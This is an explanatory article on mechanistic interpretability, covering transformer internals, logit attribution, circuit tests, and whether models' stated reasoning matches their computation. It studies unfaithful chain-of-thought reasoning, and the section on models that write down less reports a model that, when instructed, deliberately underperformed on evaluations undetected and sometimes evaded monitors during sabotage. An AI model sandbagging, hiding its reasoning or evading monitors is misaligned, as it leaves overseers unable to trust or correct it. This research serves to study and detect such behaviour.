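# Explaining a language model's next-token prediction from its weights and activations

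## What happens inside a transformer when it predicts a token?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a short unit of text, often a word or a piece of one. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. To write a reply, the model predicts one token, a program adds that token to the text, and the model runs again. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain which computations inside the network made one token more probable than another, and how the network's numbers produced those computations.

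The numbers in a transformer are either weights or activations. Training fixes the weights (also called parameters), which are the same for every prompt and determine how the model processes any text. Activations are the temporary values the network computes as it processes a particular input. Their number grows in proportion to the prompt's length, while the number of weights stays constant (Giunti and Garavaglia, 2026, *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*). GPT-2 small, an old OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test subject, has 124 million weights.

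### The forward pass

A forward pass is a single run from text to prediction. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for showing people without machine-learning training what a model does with their input, and it uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so the seven-word prompt becomes about ten tokens.

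The network first replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) from the embedding matrix, a table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and can have tens of thousands in large models. Some models also add a vector that marks the token's position in the text, while others incorporate position later, during attention.

This vector is the start of the residual stream at its token position. Each layer then updates the stream twice, once with an attention block and once with an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward block):

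$$x' = x + \operatorname{Attn}(\operatorname{norm}(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \operatorname{MLP}(\operatorname{norm}(x')).$$

Here "norm" rescales the vectors to keep them at a workable size. The plus sign is important because it means each layer adds its output to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream equals the original embedding plus everything the layers have added so far, so what one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless a later component adds its negative.

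Attention heads are the only components that move information between token positions. GPT-2 small has twelve in each of its twelve layers. Write $z_j$ for the normalised stream at position $j$. The output of a head at position $i$ is then

$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,z_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q z_i)\cdot(W_K z_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right).$$

The four $W$ matrices are weights, and $d_h$ is the length of the head's internal vectors. The head computes a query $W_Q z_i$ from the current position $i$ and a key $W_K z_j$ from each position $j\le i$, which excludes later tokens. The query's dot product with each key is a score, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to one. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become shares of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

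The query and key determine which positions the head reads from. The product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head reads from the vector at position $j$ and in which direction it adds this to the stream at position $i$. In the Colosseum prompt, a head at the final "of" might give most of its attention to the last piece of "Colosseum" and add a vector that makes Italian cities more likely. Giunti and Garavaglia stress that the keys and values, which the network computes from the prompt, act as weights here, since they determine how the network transforms other vectors. The influence of one word on another therefore depends on the prompt as well as on the weights.

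The MLP block works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small, and each neuron has a read vector $r_u$ and a write vector $w_u$, both made of weights. On an input $z$ it computes one number and adds a multiple of its write vector to the stream:

$$a_u=\phi(r_u\cdot z),\qquad \text{contribution}=a_u\,w_u.$$

The function $\phi$ is a fixed curve. A common choice, GELU, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to nearly zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) compares a neuron to a memory lookup, with the read vector detecting a pattern and the write vector holding what the network retrieves when the pattern is present. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the stream but write to it in the same way.

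The curve $\phi$ makes the mathematics much harder because one cannot multiply together the matrices on either side of it. In a model without MLPs, holding the recorded attention shares fixed makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens (ignoring normalisation), so one can multiply the matrices out.

### From logits to a token

After the last layer the network normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $U_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a score for each token, its logit $\ell_t$. This happens at every position, since each position yields a prediction of the token after it, but only the prediction at the last position matters for continuing the text. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

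$$p_t=\frac{e^{\ell_t/T}}{\sum_s e^{\ell_s/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. At $T=1$ it changes nothing, and lower values concentrate the probability on the most likely tokens.

The network outputs this distribution, and separate code then picks the token, either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "Rome" has probability 0.9, random draws will produce some other token about once in ten runs. The weights and activations can explain why "Rome" had probability 0.9, but not why a particular draw produced a different token. Researchers therefore mostly try to explain the distribution, or how much more probable one token is than another.

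The chosen token is added to the text, and the model runs again. Lincroft and colleagues note that each run uses only the weights and the text so far. A 500-token answer takes 500 predictions, and an unlikely token drawn near the start becomes part of the input to every later prediction.

### Adding up the contributions

Since every component adds its output to the stream, one can take the final stream apart again into the embedding and the outputs $y_k$ of the individual heads and neurons at that position. The unembedding is linear, so each piece should contribute separately to each logit. Only the last normalisation is in the way, because it divides by a number $\sigma$ that depends on the whole stream. The usual remedy is to hold $\sigma$ at the value it had on the run in question. The lead of token A over token B then becomes a plain sum:

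$$\ell_A-\ell_B=\sum_k \frac{(\gamma\odot y_k)\cdot(U_A-U_B)}{\sigma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a list of learned gains and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. (Some versions of the normalisation also subtract a mean, which is linear too, or add a learned offset, which appears as one more term.) Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

A single logit has no absolute meaning, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is a reason to work with the difference between two logits. At temperature 1, that difference equals the difference in the two tokens' log-probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) explains, and raising $e$ to that power gives the odds of one token against the other.

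Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is "Rome" and B is "Paris", and that only three components matter. A late attention head contributes +1.2 to the lead, an MLP neuron +0.8, and a second head −0.5. The lead is 1.2 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.5, and $e^{1.5}\approx 4.5$, so "Rome" is about 4.5 times as probable as "Paris". The probabilities could be 45% and 10%, or 9% and 2%, depending on the rest of the vocabulary. A component's contribution also depends on which two tokens are compared. One that favours all Italian cities equally would add a lot to the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" but nothing to its lead over "Milan".

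A head's output is itself a sum over source positions, so its contribution can be split further into parts from individual tokens, such as "Colosseum" and "city". *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses this split to compare how much two stretches of a prompt contribute directly to the next token's logit.

In an example from a real model, *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) finds that the summed contributions overestimate the exact lead of 4.31 logits by only 0.04. The final layer contributes only +0.7 in total because the contributions of its features (properties of the input that the network represents) largely cancel. Features related to verifying and checking contribute +3.5, but others, such as those for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of that.

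Cancellation on this scale seems to be normal. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) examined eighteen models and found that the contributions pushing away from the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net contribution towards it. The number of components behind a prediction therefore depends on which total they are measured against. It is 3,000 to 200,000 when the total is the sum of all contributions regardless of sign, but only dozens for the same predictions when it is the net contribution. Oskin prefers the second count and regards the opposing contributions as a by-product of keeping the residual stream organised. That may be right for much of the opposition, but in the example above the −0.5 affects the lead just as the +1.2 does, and without the −0.5 the lead would be 2.0.

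Holding $\sigma$ fixed makes the terms add up properly, but a component's term doesn't measure how much the logit would change if the component were absent, because removing it changes $\sigma$ and so rescales everything else. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in GPT-2 small. For each attention head, over 1,000 sequences, they compared its fixed-$\sigma$ contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream and recomputed the normalisation. On average, the two differed by 49% of the typical size of the change. When they fine-tuned the model to use constant scaling instead of normalisation, the gap fell to zero.

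Some neurons affect predictions almost entirely through this blind spot. They change the divisor $\sigma$, which stretches or shrinks all leads together and so makes the model more or less confident. Baroni and colleagues studied three of these "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 Medium. The neurons push all logits about equally, so they barely change any lead directly. Replacing their activations with average values still made the original model's predictions worse, but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

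Even if normalisation were harmless, the sum would have a larger limitation, because it shows which components wrote last but not what caused their outputs. Suppose the +1.2 came from a head that copied a vector from the "Colosseum" position to the "of" position. Neurons in early layers may have supplied that vector's content by adding information about location at "Colosseum". Those neurons never wrote to the final position, so their direct contribution is zero by construction, even though the head would have had nothing useful to copy without them. The +1.2 also doesn't show why the head attended to "Colosseum" rather than "city", which depended on queries and keys that other components had shaped.

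The direct score can mislead even at a single position. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. A later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote, to the point where the earlier head's score has the wrong sign. Or a head's output may favour the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it, in which case the direct score misses the head. Both errors are worst for early layers. They matter more because, according to Oskin, the unembedding can pick up the prediction only in the last few layers, so a direct tally will tend to credit late components regardless of what happened before them.

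### Why the numbers are not yet an explanation

Anyone who runs an open model can print every weight and activation. A full log of the Colosseum run would reproduce the logits to the last digit, but it would not show what the numbers represent, which multiplications could be dropped without changing the answer, or what the model would have predicted if the sentence had named the Eiffel Tower.

The model's computation is hard to interpret partly because most of the individual numbers have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. The 400th entry of the stream therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Individual neurons are more likely to be meaningful because $\phi$ acts on each of them separately, but many respond to several unrelated things,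 perhaps because the network represents more features than it has neurons (the superposition hypothesis).

The other difficulty is size. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs, where one can multiply the weights out into tables in which every entry has a clear meaning, such as how much attending to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table for one head has 2.5 billion entries, far too many to hold in mind. They concluded that no algorithmic mystery remained in these models, but only in the sense in which one understands a giant regression or a large database. A usable explanation has to be much shorter than the network, and shortening it can introduce errors that a full record of the computation would not contain.

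Researchers first looked for such summaries in image models. In 2018 Chris Olah started working out how the behaviour of single neurons arises from their weights. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a research programme, using mainly InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its three claims, presented as speculative, were that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in its activations, that weights connect features into circuits which people can study rigorously, and that similar features and circuits form in different models. Its best example was a family of neurons that detect curves at different angles. Each takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights arranged along the curve for detectors of a similar orientation and negative weights for those of the opposite orientation. When the researchers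 set the weights by hand to follow this pattern, the artificial version behaved much like the original. They also met the main obstacle early, when they found a neuron that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the programme to language models in 2021 and compared the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. They proposed interpreting attention heads by separating the query-key matrices from the output-value matrices, and they described induction heads, which continue sequences that have already occurred in the text. The models they analysed had at most two layers and no MLPs. MLP layers hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard transformer, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that they had made much less progress on understanding them.

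## Why is the model's own account of its reasoning not enough?

Most chat models will explain an answer in plain English if a user asks. If those explanations were reliable, researchers would have much less need to trace logits back through attention heads and neurons. To judge their reliability, we have to distinguish between the text a model writes before its answer, the text it writes afterwards to explain the answer, and the arithmetic inside each forward pass.

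Researchers call the reasoning a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. Developers now train many models to produce long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this training teaches the company's models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

A chain of thought helps cause the answer, because every token in it becomes input to all later predictions. It also makes longer calculations possible. An attention head in layer 10 can read only the activations that earlier positions had at the input to layer 10. If the network computes an intermediate result in layer 60, layers 1 to 60 can use it at later positions only if it affects which token the model outputs, since that token is then fed back in as input. A calculation with more consecutive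 steps than the network has layers therefore has to pass through the text.

For fixed weights, the prompt and the tokens generated so far completely determine the next token's probabilities, but the network may not use the words as a reader would. Suppose a user asks a medical question and adds "I think it's B", and the model writes four clinical reasons for B before answering B. Both the reasons and the user's guess are in the input when the model produces its answer. An attention head may have copied B from the guess, and the guess may also have shaped the reasons.

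The text also records only a small part of the model's computation. One token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most about 16 bits of information, while the residual stream that produced it has hundreds or thousands of entries. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model used. A chain of thought can be unfaithful by including a step that played no part in the model's reasoning or by omitting something that did.

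An explanation the model writes after its answer cannot have influenced that answer. It could still be accurate, because attention heads can read the activations at the positions where the model computed the answer. But the model could also produce a plausible explanation without using those activations, because its training data contains many explanations of similar answers.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

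*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compared a model's explanation of how it reached an answer with the computation that produced the answer. The paper studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, mainly using attribution graphs. An attribution graph is a diagram of how strongly the active features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

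For 36+59, the graph shows two parallel pathways. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 57 feed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which feeds into a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit exactly. Features for a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds into a feature for sums ending in 5. The model outputs 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

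To find out what each feature responds to, the researchers recorded its activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the results on a grid with one number along each axis. A feature for sums near 92 should appear as a diagonal band, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" as regularly spaced dots.

The researchers then had the model answer the same question in one word and asked how it had got the result. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9, "resulting in 95". This is the method schools teach. The researchers traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so asking for a one-word answer had not changed the model's method.

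The model's explanation is partly right. The feature for 6 plus 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, which many people also use for that step. But carrying is sequential, because a person can't finish the tens column without knowing whether the ones column produces a carry. In the traced computation, the model estimates the sum without first working out the last digit.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its method of adding is whatever training produced to get the digits right. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method. If the model had written out the carry before answering, those tokens would have been part of the input to the final prediction, and the same explanation might have described a real step.

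Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the feature for 6 plus 9 does what its label suggests in a text that contains no explicit sum, a list of academic citations. One entry is for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume is from 1960, so the year is 1959 plus 36, or 1995, and the feature is active there. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected from a sum ending in 8.

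This is strong evidence that the feature matters, but it is one case in one model, and the researchers chose to present cases where their method worked. They estimate that the graphs give them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. The example shows that a fluent, plausible explanation of a correct answer can describe a method the model didn't use, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

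### Experiments with hints

To measure how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, researchers mostly use an easier test that doesn't require looking inside the model. They ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option D. If the model switches to D when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

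Turpin and colleagues used similar cues in 2023. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises their result as showing that models can use a chain of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt. Models at that time had not gone through the reinforcement learning that produces today's long chains of thought, so it remained unclear whether newer ones would do better.

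Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran the test on three reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions. When the hint had influenced its answer, DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. The other non-reasoning models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also did much worse than the reasoning models.

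That is a large improvement, but in 41% of cases R1 still did not describe something that had changed its answer. Some of these may be false alarms, since a model that samples its tokens at random sometimes switches answers by chance. Chua and Evans also found evidence that training with reward models, networks that score a model's responses, makes those responses less faithful. One possible reason is that a confident argument tends to score better than an admission that the answer came from a hint.

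How often a model acknowledges a hint depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that Chua and Evans tested only sycophancy hints, in which someone suggests an answer that the model might adopt to please them. It also reports that Cornish and Rogers gave R1 445 logic puzzles, and the model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Part of this gap may not be unfaithfulness, because if R1 would have solved a puzzle anyway, the helpful hint didn't cause the answer and an account of its reasoning need not mention it. Still, results of 59%, 95% and under 2% for the same model make it hard to describe a model's faithfulness with a single rate.

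Hints are also artificial, and a model's stated reasoning might be more faithful without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* therefore looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks, without hints or other changes to the prompt. Suppose a model answers "yes" both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A. If it supports each answer with a different argument, at least one argument is bad, and a general bias towards "yes" may have produced both answers. Reasoning models were more faithful than others on this test too, but not entirely faithful.

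Another approach is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut short Claude models' chains of thought, inserted mistakes and paraphrased the text, and the models could often still reach the correct answer. If a model gives the same answer without the last half of its reasoning, it didn't need that half. An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is harder to interpret, because the model may have corrected for the mistake without writing the correction down. In that case the text affected the computation, but a reader could not reconstruct how.

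All these experiments compare inputs with outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* recounts a 2024 objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how it works internally. A failed test can show that a chain of thought left out a cause, but a passed test is weaker evidence, because a model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe how it affected the answer and may leave out other causes that the experimenters didn't think to vary.

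### Models that write down less

In 2026 the developers of the strongest models reported that written reasoning was becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is "much more capable" than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. As a model gets better at this, more of its decisions happen inside forward passes, where a reader of the chain of thought can't see them. Lindsey gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly.

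OpenAI found a similar decline in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The decline was in monitorability, which is how well someone who reads a model's reasoning and outputs can detect unwanted behaviour. Monitorability is related to faithfulness but distinct from it. *Lie to Me* describes work showing that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors from its reasoning.

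OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being detected. It could also sometimes get past the monitors when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

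OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline in monitorability to the model's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Shorter reasoning is probably not the whole cause. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths", so the drop remains when the two models write about the same amount.

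OpenAI notes that the findings from these tests rest largely on cases where it told Astra to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when instructed, but not that it hides its reasons in ordinary use. OpenAI also found that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

The decline nevertheless affects other measurements that rely on written reasoning. OpenAI counts how often Astra reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI revised the section on this count to stress that it covers only what the model writes down. If a later model considered the same things but stopped writing them down, the count would fall even though what drives its behaviour had not changed.

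### What the text can still reveal

There is a good argument that written reasoning will remain informative on hard problems, where it matters most. The number of layers limits how many consecutive steps a model can carry out in one forward pass, so a hard enough problem forces it to write out intermediate results. The Astra results are consistent with this. OpenAI reports that the model still appears to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need. The company also found no sign of steganography, in which a model hides reasoning in text that seems to be about something else. It concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

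This protection depends on a limit to how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down, and Mythos 5.2 suggests that stronger models can do more of it. The argument also doesn't cover the many consequential decisions that take little reasoning, such as whether to go along with a user's suggestion. Even when the model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the chain of thought doesn't explain why the model chose each token in it. If a model writes "so the patient probably has an infection" and then answers accordingly, the sentence may explain the answer, but it doesn't show which computation made "infection" more probable than "allergy".

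Unlike the explanation about carrying, some statements that models make about themselves seem to depend on the internal states they refer to. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers that it can't find a record of a sports figure of that name. When the researchers had it continue a sentence about him without the usual chat format, it made up the answer "pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues see signs of simple circuits that track the extent of the model's knowledge. If so, the model's statement that it doesn't know something can reflect its internal state.

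Researchers who study introspection ask more generally whether a model's report about an internal state depends on that state, so that the report would change if the state were different. A true report isn't sufficient evidence of introspection, because the model could have learned from its training data what language models tend to be like. Anthropic's interpretability site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, summarises the October 2025 paper *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* as evidence that models can introspect on their internal states. The addition example shows that this ability, where it exists, doesn't extend to everything the network computes.

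In one medical case, Lindsey and colleagues could compare a model's stated reason with an internal cause. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku name one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances and then explained that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt doesn't contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders, which the model had also represented as possible diagnoses. The stated reason was a real cause of the answer, but the explanation left out much, including that the pregnancy had more influence than any of the symptoms.

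Another case in the same study, a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, was less clear. The model selected chest pain as the symptom to ask about and generated a long rationale stating that the answer would change both the diagnosis and its urgency. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) both made "chest" more likely. But the listed symptoms contributed only weakly to the coronary features, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared how likely chest pain was under each diagnosis.

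## What would an explanation of a prediction have to contain?

Asking why a model wrote a particular word can mean several different things. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, distinguished three such questions using the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". If the question is why the model predicted "barking", standard methods tend to credit the preceding word, "from". That is reasonable because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" also fit. The important word is "dog" if the question is why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" if the question is why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking", presumably because people ask someone to stop a nuisance.

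To get these answers, Yin and Neubig computed how the lead of token A over token B would respond to a small change in the embedding $x_i$ of each word in the prompt:

$$S_i = x_i\cdot\nabla_{x_i}(\ell_A-\ell_B).$$

An explanation of why a model predicted one token rather than another can be tested on sentences where grammar determines which word matters. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason the last word can't be "herself". In such tests, explanations that compared two tokens picked out the right word more reliably than explanations of one token alone, which did not always do better than random scores.

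This method attributes a prediction to words in the prompt rather than to components of the network, but what a mechanistic account must include also depends on the question. If the question is why the model predicts "barking" rather than "crying", the account can leave out a neuron that raises the logits of all "-ing" verbs equally. It must include that neuron if the question is why "barking" is probable at all.

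A more ambitious explanation covers the whole distribution, including why "biting" gets more probability than "eating". Researchers then measure error with the KL divergence, $\sum_t p_t\log(p_t/q_t)$, where $p$ is the model's distribution and $q$ is the distribution it produces when only the components in the explanation are working normally. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that this measure penalises every deviation, including many that researchers did not set out to explain.

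An explanation can also cover a class of prompts, such as every sentence of the form "Can you stop the [animal] from". It then has to account for cats and meowing, and a mechanism that responds only to dogs would be at most part of it. The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, built from 15 templates, the model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56 logits. But the correct name had an average probability of only 49%. Roughly half the probability went to words other than the two names, and explaining the 3.56-logit lead doesn't explain why the model predicted a name at all.

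Even for a fixed prompt and a fixed pair of tokens, the choice of scale affects which components look important. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its starting probability. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, saw this effect when they measured which token positions mattered for recalling a fact in GPT-2 XL. The last token of the subject's name looked much more important on the probability scale than on the logit scale.

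### Tests for an explanation

Most mechanistic explanations attribute the behaviour to a set of components. These components and the connections between them form a circuit. A circuit is sufficient if it still produces the behaviour when the rest of the network carries no information about the task. It is necessary if the behaviour disappears when researchers disable it.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to illustrate the difference between necessary and sufficient components. Suppose a neuron late in the network fires only if components A and B are both active. Then each is necessary, but neither is sufficient. If the neuron instead fires when either one is active, each is sufficient, but neither is necessary. In that case, an experimenter who disabled A and B one at a time would see no effect and might conclude that neither was involved.

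Wang and colleagues ran into this problem. Their circuit includes "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When they disabled all of these heads at once, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They therefore proposed three criteria, which many later studies have used. In these criteria, $F(C)$ is the average lead when circuit $C$ works normally and every other attention head outputs its average value over similar sentences with unrelated names. $M$ is the whole model, and $C\setminus K$ is the circuit with the components in $K$ disabled.

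Faithfulness requires that $|F(M)-F(C)|$ be small. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads for which this difference is 0.46, so the circuit reproduces 87% of the lead.

Completeness requires the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ to stay similar when researchers remove the same components from both, so $|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$ should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. This test can reveal that an explanation is incomplete when a model has two identical circuits working in parallel. Either one alone is faithful, but if researchers found only one and $K$ is all of it, $C\setminus K$ is empty while the model still uses the other circuit.

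Minimality requires every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in some situation. There must be a set $K$ of other components such that disabling $v$ greatly changes the lead when $K$ is already disabled.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. They found no serious gap for subsets drawn at random or consisting of all heads of one type, but when they searched for the worst subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09 logits, 87% of the original lead. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed the lead by only about 1%. The explanation was therefore fairly faithful, roughly minimal and incomplete. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) suggests settling for sufficiency and necessity, weaker properties that every complete circuit has but that an incomplete one can also have.

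All of these tests compare outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that outputs match, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. If an explanation of the Mary and John sentences includes a step that marks John as repeated, the model's activations at the corresponding layer should contain that mark, and the later steps should use it. Others call explanatory faithfulness "mechanistic faithfulness", and the theory of causal abstraction makes the comparison of steps precise.

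An explanation should also let us predict what the model will do on inputs that weren't used to find it. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model relies on detecting repeated names, it should choose the wrong name more often when both names are repeated. To test this, they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" after the prompt introduces John and Mary but before John gives something away. On these prompts the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the increase. The prediction was fairly easy, and Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

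The remaining test is length, which a full printout of the weights and activations fails. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, measure the description length of an explanation in bits. This is better than counting components, since a count treats a simple neuron and an entire layer as one item each. They also define what it means for an explanation $E$ to be hard to vary: no small edit to $E$ should increase

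$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Suppose someone repairs an account of the Mary and John sentences by adding an exception for each sentence on which it fails. The first term rises with every exception, but so does $k$, and a pile of exceptions will usually cost more than it gains.

### How the tests conflict

A less complete circuit can match the model's output more closely than a more complete one. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler version that omitted the backup heads and the heads that push against the correct name. The gap between the circuit and the model was 0.1 logits for the simpler version and 0.46 for the full circuit, yet tests that damaged components at random easily showed that the simpler version was less complete. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that errors may cancel if researchers miss half of the components that favour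 an answer and all of those that oppose it. They call this an unsolved problem.

The criteria are even harder to reconcile when a model spreads a task over many components. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied prompts that label sentences with made-up words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and then ask for the label of a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, an open model with 1,152 attention heads, the correct label had a lead of about 1.3 nats (the same unit as a logit difference), and disabling any single head changed that lead by at most 0.14. No head was necessary on its own, but disabling a group of twenty reduced the lead by 0.74 nats.

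One reason to expect this is that no head in Qwen3-4B directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a lead of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Gao and Gao therefore describe groups of heads and what each group reads and writes, instead of looking for a minimal list. Some of these heads might still pass Wang and colleagues' minimality test, which disables other heads first, but Gao and Gao did not run it.

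They did test sufficiency, by keeping chosen heads at the last position of the prompt and replacing the output of all the others there. With 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the model's lead. With 189, it overshot the model's lead. On one kind of label, the intact model's lead was 0.55 and the larger circuit's was 0.89, because the heads left out tended to reduce the lead. The gap between the circuit's lead and the model's was slightly larger there with 189 heads than with 79 (0.34 against 0.28), but on another kind of label it was much smaller (0.12 against 0.47).

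These results also depend on what replaces the missing heads. When Gao and Gao replaced them with averages over ordinary text, keeping the heads they had identified gave a lead of −0.79, and keeping a random set of the same size gave −0.83. These averages disrupted the later layers so badly that the test could not distinguish a good circuit from a random one. The test could distinguish them when the averages were taken over similar prompts.

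No formula determines how much accuracy is worth giving up for brevity. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80% of a model's performance with 1% of its components than 90% with 10%. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the right balance depends on the purpose of the explanation, since guaranteeing that a critical system is safe takes more precision than crudely steering a model. That seems correct, and it means that a claim such as "this circuit explains the prediction" is incomplete until the researchers say what they measured and how large an error they accepted.

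### What counts as a mechanism

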